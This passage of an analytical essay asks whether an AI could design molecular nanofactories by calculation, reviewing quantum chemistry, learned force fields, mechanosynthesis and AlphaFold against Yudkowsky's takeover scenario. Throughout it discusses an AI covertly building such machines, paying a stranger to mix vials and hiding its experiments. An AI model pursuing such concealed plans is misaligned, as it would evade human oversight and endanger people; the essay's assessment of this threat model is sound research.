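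Lee and colleagues give the example of a local version of coupled cluster, which simplifies the effects between distant electrons because electrons mainly affect their neighbours. On alkanes, which are chains of carbon and hydrogen, the computing required grew almost in proportion to the length of the chain, from 20 carbon atoms up to 120. The longest chain took roughly six times as much computing as the shortest, whereas with N^7 growth it would have taken about 280,000 times as much. For chains of up to 20 carbons, which chemists have measured, the error per carbon atom stayed constant. They also show a local calculation on a fragment of photosystem II, part of the machinery of photosynthesis. Calculations of this kind can handle thousands of electrons on a few computer cores.

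Alkanes are easy to calculate, though. Molecules with several metal atoms are much harder, because many arrangements of their electrons have nearly the same energy. The best-known test case is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon in nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Some researchers had suggested that ordinary computers could not handle it, and they used a simplified model, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, to estimate what a quantum computer would need to do the calculation.

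*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's lowest energy to within about 1 kcal/mol, using ordinary computers. An earlier calculation of the same kind had an error of about 63 kcal/mol.

Much of the improvement came from understanding the problem better. The iron atoms behave like small magnets that point up or down, and some of the electrons can sit in several places, which gives 78,750 possible starting arrangements. Zhai and colleagues realised that the low-energy states are mostly simple and the hard part is working out which is lowest. They ranked all the arrangements with a method that needed little computing, ranked the best 840 with a better one, and kept narrowing the list until only three needed the most demanding calculations.

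The most computationally intensive part took about 2.8 million core-hours. By their estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could do it in 46 seconds at its full theoretical speed, using about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. In theory, one very large data center can perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 200 million such calculations, but the 10^28 figure is for less precise arithmetic than chemists normally use.

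The result has some weak points. Zhai and colleagues had to extrapolate to get the final energy, and there is no formal theory for calculating the error this introduces. Their more cautious estimate of the error is 1.25 kcal/mol in either direction. The model also holds the atoms still and leaves out most of the electrons. When the researchers added more electrons, they had to use a less accurate method. Its error in the relative energies of the states could be about 5 kcal/mol, while the two lowest states were only 1.6 kcal/mol apart.

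Still, the example counts against the critics' more general claim that only an exponential amount of computing could solve such a problem. DFT studies had favoured one family of arrangements for the iron magnets, and the new calculation found an arrangement from another family that had the same energy, within the calculation's margin of error. A superintelligence might find more ways to simplify hard molecules, but nobody can say in advance how many of those molecules have a simple structure.

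### Quantum computers

The FeMo-cofactor gives some idea of how much the quantum computers titotal hoped for might help. Zhai and colleagues cite an estimate that a quantum computer could find the model's energy in 8.6 hours. An ordinary calculation that avoided extrapolation would take Frontier about 23 hours under ideal conditions. This quantum computer is hypothetical, and even if someone built it, a speedup of this size wouldn't do much to change which machines an AI could design.

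A quantum computer also needs a good starting guess, because the standard algorithm is more likely to find the lowest-energy state when the guess closely resembles it. Lee and colleagues found that for the simplest guesses, the probability of success fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about one in ten million for the FeMo-cofactor. The ranking method of Zhai and colleagues produces much better guesses, but it runs on ordinary computers and comes close to solving the problem without a quantum computer.

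The two papers share several authors, so they aren't independent evidence. Lee and colleagues also considered only the lowest-energy state, not how molecules move, and they don't rule out a smaller quantum advantage that would still be useful. Quantum computers may offer no exponential advantage in chemistry because ordinary computers already do better on typical molecules than the worst case suggests, and that explanation is the main reason the negative result matters to the computational-limits argument. The remaining barrier may be polynomial, although Lee and colleagues add that a polynomial barrier can still be impractically large.

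### What machine learning has changed

Machine learning has greatly reduced the computation needed to obtain DFT results. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's published collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations. The collection covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, and it uses the most accurate of the hybrid functionals in the comparison above. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 47 core-hours each. If each core performs 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s, as in the earlier estimate for titotal's 128-core computer, the total is about 10^24 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what a very large data center can do in a year.

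A neural network can learn from these results to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, without calculating anything about the electrons. It then works like a force field in which bonds can break. Meta's UMA models work this way. *UMA* (2025) reports that 75 million of the OMol25 calculations were available when the models were first trained, and that the training data, including other collections, covered about half a billion structures.

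Such a network is less reliable when a problem differs from its training data. Levine and colleagues tested a small UMA model, version 1.2, on several kinds of unfamiliar molecules. Compared with its errors on molecules that only had new chemical formulas, its energy errors were about twice as large for unseen reactions and 2.6 times as large for metal complexes from real crystals. Its force errors were nearly seven times as large for the unseen reactions. This matters a lot for designing molecular tools, because pressing atoms onto a surface is a reaction that few chemists have studied.

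Simulations with learned force fields can also break down before they finish. *UniFFBench* (2025), which tests such models against experimental measurements, found that the slowest model took about four times as long per step as the fastest. When it also counted how many simulations each model completed, practical efficiency differed by a factor of more than 53.

Speed is a problem for every method that follows atoms as they move. A simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a process that lasts a thousandth of a second needs a trillion steps. At 0.74 seconds per step, the fastest speed in UniFFBench, that would take about 23,000 years. Using more machines helps only up to a point, because the steps must be computed in order. Classical force fields run much faster. Researchers can also skip over long periods in which little happens,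 but the methods for doing so work best when someone already knows roughly what to look for.

### Whether a network can beat its training data

In titotal's experience, machine learning hadn't made the underlying physics more accurate, and Luise and colleagues agree that force fields trained on DFT results inherit DFT's errors. But their own network, Skala, which they developed at Microsoft, supplies the unknown term in DFT itself. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly calculated at the coupled cluster level.

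Skala's average error on the 55 tests was 2.8 kcal/mol. The best hybrid functional in the comparison had an error of 3.2, and its computation grows faster with molecule size. Some newer functionals have reported errors as low as 2.5, but they were trained on parts of the same tests. Skala is more accurate than the DFT methods titotal had in mind, though still less accurate than its training data, which agree with experiment to within about 1 kcal/mol. Once someone has done the slow, accurate calculations on many small molecules, anyone can get some of that accuracy on larger molecules with computation that grows as N^3.

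How much Skala helps with a new molecule depends on what its training data contained. Luise and colleagues also tested it on the energy needed to break 200 small molecules into separate atoms. The average error was 0.92 kcal/mol for 183 ordinary molecules and 1.23 for all 200, so the average for the other 17 was about 4.6. In those 17, as in the FeMo-cofactor, several arrangements of the electrons compete, and Skala had no training data of that kind.

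Skala also does badly on one test whose molecules resemble the machines in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Its average error in comparing different cage arrangements of 60 carbon atoms was 8.2 kcal/mol, over three times that of B3LYP, an older hybrid functional. The total energy of 60 atoms leaves more room for error than that of a small molecule, but the test shows that a good overall average doesn't guarantee good results on stiff carbon structures.

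More data may fix some of this. The first version of Skala learned from about 150,000 examples, and the error fell steadily as Luise and colleagues added more varied chemistry. With enough data, the network also began to follow the physical rule that electrons gain kinetic energy by avoiding one another, though nobody had built that rule into it. A network trained on only one kind of data mostly broke the rule. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (September 2026) brings Skala to a simulation program that handles solids and liquids as well as single molecules, a capability that designers of surfaces and tools would need.

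### Placing two carbon atoms on diamond

Mechanosynthesis means building a structure by using a tool to press reactive molecules into chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, the molecules meet at random in a liquid or gas. In 2023, titotal looked into diamond-like nanomachines and found that the main attempt to develop mechanosynthesis was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Almost everything the collaboration published was theory.

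Titotal goes through one of its calculations in detail. The tool is a small diamond-like cage that holds a pair of carbon atoms between two atoms of germanium or silicon. It has to lower the pair onto a diamond surface and leave it there. Friction can't grip single atoms, so the tool must bond to the pair and then break the bond at the right moment. Titotal compares this to a bricklayer who can pick up a brick only by gluing it to his hand.

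The DFT calculations showed that a single tool would be stable, but two tools that met face to face would fuse. One tool could also pull hydrogen atoms off another, which would make it useless. Bonding the carbon pair to the surface looked easy. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind took about 5 electronvolts (eV), more than tearing the pair off the surface again. In simulations of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool left the pair behind in one attempt out of five, and the silicon tool never did.

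A later paper from the collaboration reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. Titotal thought it very unlikely that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state. One reader replied that the result also depends on how the atoms vibrate, which could favour that state.

The two simulations probably gave different results because they treated the atoms' motion differently, so better electron calculations might not have settled the question. The collaboration put the extra energy needed to leave the pair behind at about 1 eV, or 23 kcal/mol, and typical DFT errors of 3 to 8 kcal/mol are too small to reverse such a difference.

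An experiment could have decided the matter, but nobody managed to do it. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had publicly criticised Drexler's proposals, led the collaboration's only experimental team, at the University of Nottingham. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image at atomic scale that only one group had apparently ever succeeded, and without an image Moriarty couldn't have told whether a tool had deposited anything. His team turned to silicon and used a microscope tip to operate a mechanical switch on the silicon surface. Titotal could find hardly any work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013. He guessed that at the current rate of research, Drexler's nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it is possible at all.

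An AI that trusted its calculations could work without the image, but it would be relying on predictions about placing carbon that Moriarty's team had no way to check.

### Whether the available programs are precise enough

The strongest practical doubts come from the critic who runs a molecular nanotechnology company and believed that even a billion years of thinking wouldn't produce a nanofactory. The critic says existing programs are far too imprecise to find tool movements that reliably build diamond-like structures. The simulations take days or weeks, and laboratory results that match them are very hard to get.

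Some of the critic's reasons are wrong or exaggerated. The critic said that an adequate method would scale as N^7 and could handle nothing larger than helium. But Skala's training data include about 120,000 molecules that chemists calculated at roughly that level, and local coupled cluster can handle thousands of electrons. The critic also claimed one could prove that no faster method would cover all the relevant cases accurately. When someone asked for the proof, the critic listed effects that fast methods get wrong, which doesn't prove that every fast method must get them wrong.

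Another objection, that DFT ignores exchange and correlation and with them the van der Waals forces, is mistaken. DFT approximates exchange and correlation, which is the purpose of a functional. Van der Waals forces are the weak attractions between molecules that aren't bonded to each other, and they would affect almost every moving part in Drexler's designs. Basic functionals miss most of this attraction, but chemists have standard corrections for it. Every functional in the comparison by Luise and colleagues uses one, and the average errors for 66 weakly bound pairs of molecules were only 0.07 to 0.31 kcal/mol. Errors could add up between two large surfaces, but that is a much weaker objection than the claim that DFT leaves the forces out.

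The critic also asks how an AI would know that its calculation had left out an important term. Sometimes it could find out by comparing methods. Coupled cluster becomes more accurate as it includes larger groups of electrons, so a chemist can include larger groups and see whether the answer changes. Zhai and colleagues also used a second method whose errors have a different cause, and its estimate for the FeMo-cofactor model differed from coupled cluster's by about 0.6 kcal/mol. When such methods agree, the answer is probably right, even if nobody has measured it.

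The critic's point about data is harder to answer. Scientists have measured hundreds of thousands of protein structures, but there are no comparable measurements of diamond-like machine parts. Like Skala, an AI could train on accurate calculations instead, which it would run itself on small pieces of a tool and a surface. But it couldn't be sure the results would hold for the complete tool and surface, because some effects appear only when many atoms are present. The critic gives the examples of silicon and gold, whose surface atoms rearrange in ways the programs that need less computing power fail to predict.

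The critic also says that many of the reactions in a paper by Freitas and Merkle were wrong when they tried them in the laboratory, but doesn't say which ones or by how much. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a better functional would have fixed the problem. The comment is still useful testimony, because the critic tries to make such reactions work and would benefit if calculation alone were enough.

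### Designing with wide margins

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler deals with inaccurate models by choosing parts that are easy to predict. He prefers stiff structures with wide safety margins, which should work even if the model is somewhat wrong. An engineer has this choice, but a scientist who studies nitrogenase has to deal with a difficult molecule because it is the one bacteria use.

Heat makes every part of a machine tremble, but a stiff enough arm will rarely misplace its load as a result. If the tip of an arm has a sideways stiffness *s*, the chance that it is more than a distance *d* to one side of its proper position is e^(−*sd*²/2*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a tool misplaces its load if it is off by more than half the length of a carbon–carbon bond, or 0.077 nanometres. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 40 newtons per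 metre would do this about once in three trillion attempts.

If the designer used a crude force field that overestimated the stiffness by a factor of two, the real arm would miss about once in 1.7 million attempts. That is far worse than predicted, but it may be good enough for a part with a few thousand atoms. A designer who needs no more than one mistake in a million attempts can aim for one in a trillion and accept a very inaccurate model. The critic with the nanotechnology company agrees on this point, and says that fast N^2 methods are adequate for large, rigid parts that move slowly enough not to break bonds.

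Margins can help with the chemistry too. If an unwanted outcome has an energy 23 kcal/mol higher than the right one, and the atoms have time to settle, it should occur about once in 10^17 attempts at room temperature. If the calculation overestimated the difference by 5 kcal/mol, the unwanted outcome would occur about once in 10^13 attempts. The designer can use only reactions with differences this large. But the calculation covers only the outcomes that the designer has thought of. Someone who considered only the tool and the surface would have missed that two tools might fuse.

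So an AI wouldn't have to solve the hardest electron problems to design the finished machine. It could choose a few reliable reactions, calculate them as accurately as possible, and use crude models for the moving parts. Nobody has shown that a complete nanofactory can be built from so few reactions, but neither the hardness proofs nor the steep growth in computation that accurate methods need for larger systems rules it out.

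### Building the first machine

Margins don't solve the problem of building the first machine. Only a machine that can already place atoms precisely could make stiff, diamond-like parts. The proteins in Yudkowsky's first factory are typically less than a hundredth as stiff as diamond. If the arm in the example were a hundredth as stiff, it would be out of position about three-quarters of the time.

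Enzymes avoid this problem by enclosing a molecule and holding it from several sides, and a protein factory could perhaps do the same. But its designer would then have to predict how flexible molecules move in water, the kind of problem Drexler's approach is meant to avoid. Titotal adds that a protein machine wouldn't stop diamond-building tools from sticking to each other. He also doubts that a wobbly biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled instrument does.

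Errors in the calculations also matter more for proteins. A folded protein is often only 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than the same chain unfolded. An error of a few kcal/mol would hardly affect the result for a stiff diamond part, but it could lead to the wrong prediction about whether a protein part keeps its shape. An AI would probably fail to calculate this from the electrons up with any of the methods on the ladder, so the plan depends on whether it can find another way to predict how proteins behave.

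## Protein folding and what a computational shortcut establishes

Since 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's AI company DeepMind, has been able to predict the shapes of most natural proteins within minutes to hours without simulating how they fold. Nobody can reliably calculate from the behavior of its electrons whether a protein will keep its shape, but for most natural proteins that calculation is now rarely needed. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that arguments that a task can't be done because the calculation is impossible are unreliable. His critics reply that AlphaFold worked for reasons that don't apply to nanofactories.

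### Why folding looked hopeless

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1961 experiments on a small enzyme, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that the sequence of amino acids can determine this shape by itself. As Rothman explains in *Starting at Go* (2023), this made folding a problem in physics. The chain should settle into the lowest-energy state it can reach, so a computer that could find that state could predict the shape.

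Protein folding is hard to compute because a chain of amino acids has so many possible shapes. A simple model puts each amino acid on a point of a three-dimensional grid, with the next one on a neighbouring point. The chain can continue in five directions at every step, since it can't go straight back. A chain of 100 amino acids therefore has up to 3 × 10^68 shapes, although in many of these it would run into itself. One much-studied version has only two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water and those that don't, and each contact between two water-avoiding ones lowers the energy by the same amount.

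*Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* (Hart and Istrail, 1995) reports that even for this toy problem, researchers who checked every shape had got no further than chains of about 30 amino acids, while real proteins typically have hundreds. Theorists had recently proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard in some simple models. A review quoted in the paper said these proofs "lend intellectual rigor to the existing pessimism".

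The same review expressed hope for approximate methods, because in predicting protein structure "exactness is not such a central issue". Hart and Istrail developed a very fast one that guarantees at least three-eighths of the best possible energy. But that guarantee isn't much use for predicting a shape, because a chain with three-eighths of the right number of contacts may look nothing like the real protein. An approximate answer did turn out to be enough for folding, but a completely different method produced it.

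Simulating the physics didn't work well either. A folding chain can get stuck in many states that are stable but wrong, and Rothman says this made simulation intractable in all but the simplest cases, even while computing power grew exponentially. Models of the forces inside a protein also weren't accurate enough. Many large proteins don't fold efficiently on their own. In a living cell, other proteins called chaperones free them when they get stuck and keep them from clumping together.

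### How AlphaFold avoided the simulation

By around 2010, researchers had begun to look for clues in evolution instead. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes even though their sequences differ. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. For example, when one becomes bulkier, its neighbour may have to become smaller. Two positions that keep changing together are therefore probably in contact, even if far apart along the chain. Each contact rules out an enormous number of shapes.

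DeepMind's first AlphaFold used this kind of evidence in 2018 and beat 96 competitors, but its median error was 6.6 ångströms. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a hydrogen atom.) John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's redesign, had spent three years at a company that built special computers to simulate proteins. Rothman recounts that Jumper doubted he would ever have so much computing power again and turned to machine learning methods that needed less.

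Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the new version works:

1. Search programs look through databases for sequences related to the target protein and line them up, position by position. One of the databases covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The programs also look for similar proteins whose shapes scientists have already measured.
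2. The network keeps two tables, one for the lined-up sequences and one for what it has inferred about each pair of amino acids in the target.
3. A stack of 48 processing blocks passes information back and forth between the tables. The blocks compare pairs in triangles: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. Another part of the network turns the table of pairs into a three-dimensional shape. All the amino acids start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them all at once. The chain may come apart while this happens, which lets the network correct one region without dragging the rest along.
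5. The network feeds its results back in and repeats the whole process several times.
6. It then estimates how accurate each part of the predicted shape is.

Real proteins do not fold this way. A conventional force field corrects the bonds at the end, but Jumper and colleagues found that this did not make the predicted shape more accurate.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of measured structures. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, and trained a new network on a mixture of the measured structures and the more confident predictions. Training one network took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. At the cores' full theoretical speed, that is roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a millionth of what one very large data center can perform in a year. Predicting the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids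 takes about a minute on a single graphics chip. Simulating the same protein for a thousandth of a second would take a trillion steps.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind test held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The median error for the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst 5 per cent of each prediction, was 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2, less than the width of a carbon atom, and 2.8 Å for the next best method. Rothman says almost two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as the best experiments. Another group soon built a similar network that was almost as accurate. Its paper, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, notes that methods that learn from known structures had outperformed those that model the folding process.

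AlphaFold needs so little computing partly because scientists had already done so much laboratory work. Jumper and colleagues say that measuring one protein's structure takes months to years, and that this had been done for about 100,000 different proteins. Even at three months each, that would be 25,000 years of work. The rest of AlphaFold's evidence comes from the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins. Its accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 relatives in the databases. Removing two of the sequence databases barely affected predictions for most of the test proteins, but made a few much worse.

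### What the models can do in 2026

Predicting the shape of a single protein chain is now mostly routine. Liu, Neupane and Cheng (2025), in *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering*, say AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are highly accurate for most single chains but still have trouble with some that have few relatives or several complicated sections.

A factory's proteins must also hold other molecules and work on them. AlphaFold 3 and similar co-folding models predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that on a standard test AlphaFold 3 placed the smaller molecule within 2 Å of its true position about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method. When the test specified where on the protein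 the molecule binds, AlphaFold 3 succeeded over 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for a traditional physics-based program.

Masters and colleagues then tested whether such models had learned any physics. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed all 11 of the amino acids that hold it. When they replaced these with the smallest amino acid, all four models they tested still predicted that the ATP would stay in place. This is limited evidence against the models, because in a physics simulation the ATP still stayed bound 42 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the natural protein. When they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead, the ATP never stayed bound in the simulation, but two of the models still placed it entirely inside the pocket. Some predictions had overlapping atoms.

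Masters and colleagues found the same problem when they made the same kinds of change to 285 protein complexes. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally got right, it still predicted the same position for the smaller molecule after the changes, and its confidence score was little help in detecting the problem. This is probably because the database search finds the same related proteins with or without the 11 altered amino acids, so most of the network's input doesn't change.

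The models do capture some physics, though. In another test, Masters and colleagues attached more and more small chemical groups to a sugar, which made it fit its enzyme less well. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket. Another model, Chai-1, removed it after the first change, which Masters and colleagues consider correct. But in their simulation the sugar stayed bound 81 per cent of the time after one change and only came loose after two, so Chai-1 seems to have removed it too early.

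Similarity to the training data explains much of the success. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. Predictions were more accurate for structures that more closely resembled something in the training data. In unfamiliar cases, the models usually found the right pocket but often misplaced the molecule inside it. A newer model trained on over 25,000 additional entries did no better on these cases. The models did somewhat better with molecules that occur in many different proteins, which suggests that more varied data would help.

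Predictions can be useful even when they are partly wrong. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for molecules that bind to particular proteins. The protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2 seemed less accurate than measured shapes at reproducing known cases of binding, but searches that used the predicted shapes found about as many new molecules, of similar quality. The searches relied on laboratory tests to rule out candidates that didn't work.

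Predicting how a protein moves is harder than predicting the shape it ends up in. A protein machine that grips, turns and releases a molecule has to go through several shapes in the right order. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape, and Rothman points out that how the protein gets there is a separate, still unanswered question. Newer models can produce several possible shapes for one protein, but Masters and colleagues cite research that found that, for proteins that switch between two shapes, the correct predictions came from memorised structures.

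Designing a protein reverses the task, since the designer knows what the protein should do and has to find a sequence that does it. A common approach is to have one network propose a shape and another propose sequences for it, then use a predictor such as AlphaFold to discard sequences that would probably fold differently. The designers then have the remaining candidates made and test them. The number that work varies greatly from target to target. Proteins that stick to a chosen molecule are generally much easier to design than enzymes, which have to hold several atoms in precise positions during a reaction.

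A success rate that is excellent for a drug company may be too low for a plan that gets only one attempt. Suppose half of all designs work and a nanofactory needs ten different parts. An AI that orders one design for each part would get a complete working set about once in a thousand attempts. If it orders five versions of each part and has the stranger mix all fifty, it has a 73 per cent chance of getting at least one working version of every part, provided that failures are independent and the faulty proteins don't interfere with the others. Redundancy can therefore make up for a lot of uncertainty about individual parts, but not for a mistake that affects every version of a part, such as a wrong assumption about how it joins the next one.

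### The argument from 2008

In a forum comment, Yudkowsky uses AlphaFold to attack the reasoning of people who doubt the nanofactory scenario. He says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. He also considered it the least likely step on the way to nanotechnology, and claimed only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins whose folding was unusually easy to predict. Instead, AlphaFold, an AI far below human level in most respects, learned to predict how natural proteins fold in general.

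Doubters in 2008 could have pointed to the many weak forces in a protein and to the intermediate states it must pass through, any of which might go wrong. Yudkowsky argues that this objection would have counted even more strongly against AlphaFold than against a superintelligence designing a few well-chosen proteins. Someone who predicted in 2008 that AlphaFold would succeed and the superintelligence would fail could fairly cite that prediction now, but he doubts that anyone who reasons like today's critics would have made it.

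The review that Hart and Istrail quote was pessimistic about protein folding, and Naam still listed folding among his examples of stubborn problems in 2014. But another participant, who largely shares Yudkowsky's view, looked for old claims that folding was infeasible and found fewer good examples than expected. The review also left open whether "some clever algorithm, yet to be invented" might solve the problem.

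One failed prediction also doesn't show how often this kind of reasoning fails. To estimate that, someone would have to count all the problems that experts once called intractable, including those still unsolved, which get less attention than successes like AlphaFold. For example, ordinary computers still can't break well-designed ciphers, despite decades of effort and large rewards.

Critics also respond that natural proteins are a special set. Proteins that fold unreliably are usually of little use to an organism, so evolution has mostly kept those that fold well. AlphaFold may therefore have learned the easy cases of a problem that remains hard in general, which would explain why its success doesn't conflict with the proofs of NP-hardness. Even natural proteins sometimes misfold, as prions do in mad cow disease.

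This doesn't answer Yudkowsky very well, because a designer can also choose easy cases, and has far more sequences to choose from than evolution has tried. The designer's main disadvantage is that a completely new protein has no relatives, so AlphaFold would have to predict its shape without related sequences, the evidence that matters most for many natural proteins.

Data is a bigger difference, since nothing like the Protein Data Bank exists for diamond-like parts. One critic adds that nature had already simplified the protein problem by using a few standard building blocks that stick together in fairly predictable ways. The same critic says that scientists understand the functions of proteins much less well than their shapes. Even with the exact shape of a new protein, an AI may not be able to predict whether the protein will do its job.

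Titotal accepts that AlphaFold proved people wrong about how accurately anyone could predict protein folding. But he sees no reason why a problem in another field should be equally difficult, and he describes AlphaFold as about 90 per cent accurate rather than 99.9. If those figures were the chances that each part of a machine works, a 100-part machine would work about once in 38,000 attempts at 90 per cent, and nine times out of ten at 99.9. Accuracy isn't quite the same as the chance that a part works, since a slightly inaccurate prediction may still be good enough and an AI could avoid parts that AlphaFold is unsure about. Still, designing a machine with many parts requires much better predictions than studying one protein.

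One reader of titotal's essay pointed out that the band gap and protein folding are also hard for different reasons. A classical force field can describe a protein reasonably well, and a large part of the difficulty is how long the simulation has to run, whereas a band gap depends on the electrons themselves. AlphaFold removed the need for a long simulation, but it didn't give us a better way to calculate what electrons do. I think this is the best reason to doubt that the same method will solve the band gap problem, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could design proteins.

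### What carries over to other tasks

AlphaFold refutes the claim that predicting a natural protein's shape requires searching through all its possible shapes or simulating how its atoms move. It should also make people less confident in similar claims about other tasks, especially those based only on how much computing the known methods need. The more closely a task resembles protein folding, the more their confidence should fall.

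A computational shortcut for one task doesn't show that another task has one. AlphaFold predicts enzyme structures well, but it can't calculate the band gap of zinc oxide. It also doesn't make the hardest cases of protein folding any easier, because it has no guarantee of predicting the right structure for a particular sequence.

A predicted structure may also be too inaccurate for a new use. In the earlier example of a tool that places carbon atoms, an error of 0.77 Å was enough to put them in the wrong place, and AlphaFold's median error in 2020 was 0.96 Å. That is accurate enough to recognise which pocket a drug might fit, but not to determine where a reaction will happen. Even if the prediction is correct, the protein still has to be made, and one that folds as predicted in a cell, with the help of chaperones, may clump and be useless in a beaker.

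Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which accurately described the orbits of the planets. Newton later found the principles behind them, which also apply to cannonballs and tides. Someone who understands the underlying principles can apply them to new cases, but a network that has learned regularities in one kind of data may be extremely accurate there and of little use elsewhere.

A shortcut is more likely to carry over to another task under these conditions:

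- The tasks share a lot of structure. What AlphaFold learns from one protein helps with the next because both consist of the same 20 amino acids, joined in the same way.
- There is plenty of data about the new task, or someone can produce it at a reasonable cost.
- People can check answers quickly and cheaply, so they find out where the method fails.
- The new use tolerates errors, as a search for drugs does when laboratory tests follow.

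Suppose a program could calculate the energy of any molecule to within 1 kcal/mol, using computing power that grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. The learned methods for electrons are a step in this direction. The program would carry over well to the tools and surfaces of a nanofactory, because the same equation governs the electrons in all of them. Its developers could run slower methods to produce more training data and to check the program on small molecules. A designer could allow for the remaining errors by choosing reactions with wide margins. If the program also worked on materials unlike any in its training data, it would answer much of titotal's argument about the limits of calculation.

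Simulating a thousandth of a second of a protein's motion in steps of one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) would take about three years, even if the program needed only a ten-thousandth of a second to compute each step. A computational shortcut for predicting how the protein folds could avoid that simulation, but it wouldn't show whether a molecular factory built from such proteins would work, or what else is in the beaker with them.

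Suppose a company announces a model that correctly predicted 90 per cent of one volunteer's choices over a month. That figure could mean little if the choices were easy to predict. If she has coffee on nine mornings out of ten, a program that always predicts coffee does just as well. The data also comes from ordinary days and includes nothing like a stranger offering her money to mix some vials. What the model learned about her habits may not apply to her neighbour. An AI could test its predictions about her breakfast every morning, but could perhaps test only once whether she would keep a dangerous secret. The model might be very useful to a shop, which loses little when a prediction is wrong, but much less useful for a plan that one refusal could expose.

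### A proof about fluids

A real announcement shows how easily people can mistake one kind of advance for another. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers and weather forecasters use them every day. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys the equations can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, by one of the company's unreleased AI systems, that such a flow can develop a singularity in a finite time.

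According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. They described a vortex that tightens and spins faster without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it.

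Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it, because its 166 pages were so hard to read.

The proof concerns what solutions of the fluid equations can do. It doesn't provide a faster way to calculate them, so it doesn't enable AI to predict the weather or how a cloud of nanomachines would spread through the air. A weather program still has to divide the atmosphere into small cells and work out the flow in each one, step by step. The proof doesn't improve measurements of today's weather either. In a real fluid, the speed can't become infinite, because the equations would stop describing the fluid accurately before that happened.

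The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that understanding the equations more deeply would probably give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. Those models would be a further advance, and researchers would have to test how accurate they were and how much computing they saved.

The proof is better evidence of what AI can do in mathematics. Mathematics meets some of the conditions for an ability to carry over to new tasks, since different proofs often use related techniques and Lean can check an attempt without a laboratory. But NPR notes that human mathematicians were already closing in on a solution. An AI that designs molecules has no equivalent of Lean to check whether a protein will work in the laboratory.

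## Whether experiments can replace calculation

An AI that can't calculate what a new protein will do could have someone make the protein and observe it. By the earlier estimate, a program with a learned force field would need about 23,000 years to simulate a thousandth of a second of the protein's motion. The real motion takes only that thousandth of a second, and it reflects the exact laws of physics and the effects of every impurity in the beaker.

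Engineers routinely use experiments in place of calculation. A reader of *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay that disputes Yudkowsky's plan, quotes Drexler on steel. Engineers find the strength of a particular grade of steel by looking it up in a table or pulling a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. They can then use the result to design any number of bridges and cars.

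An experiment can also supply missing information, which extra computing power can't do. But it takes time, materials and someone to carry it out, and nobody can test a sample of something that can't be made yet. Most of the critics accept that experiments could eventually fill the gaps in an AI's calculations. They disagree with Yudkowsky about how many experiments the AI would need, how long they would take, and whether it could hide them.

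### Why a new machine takes many trials

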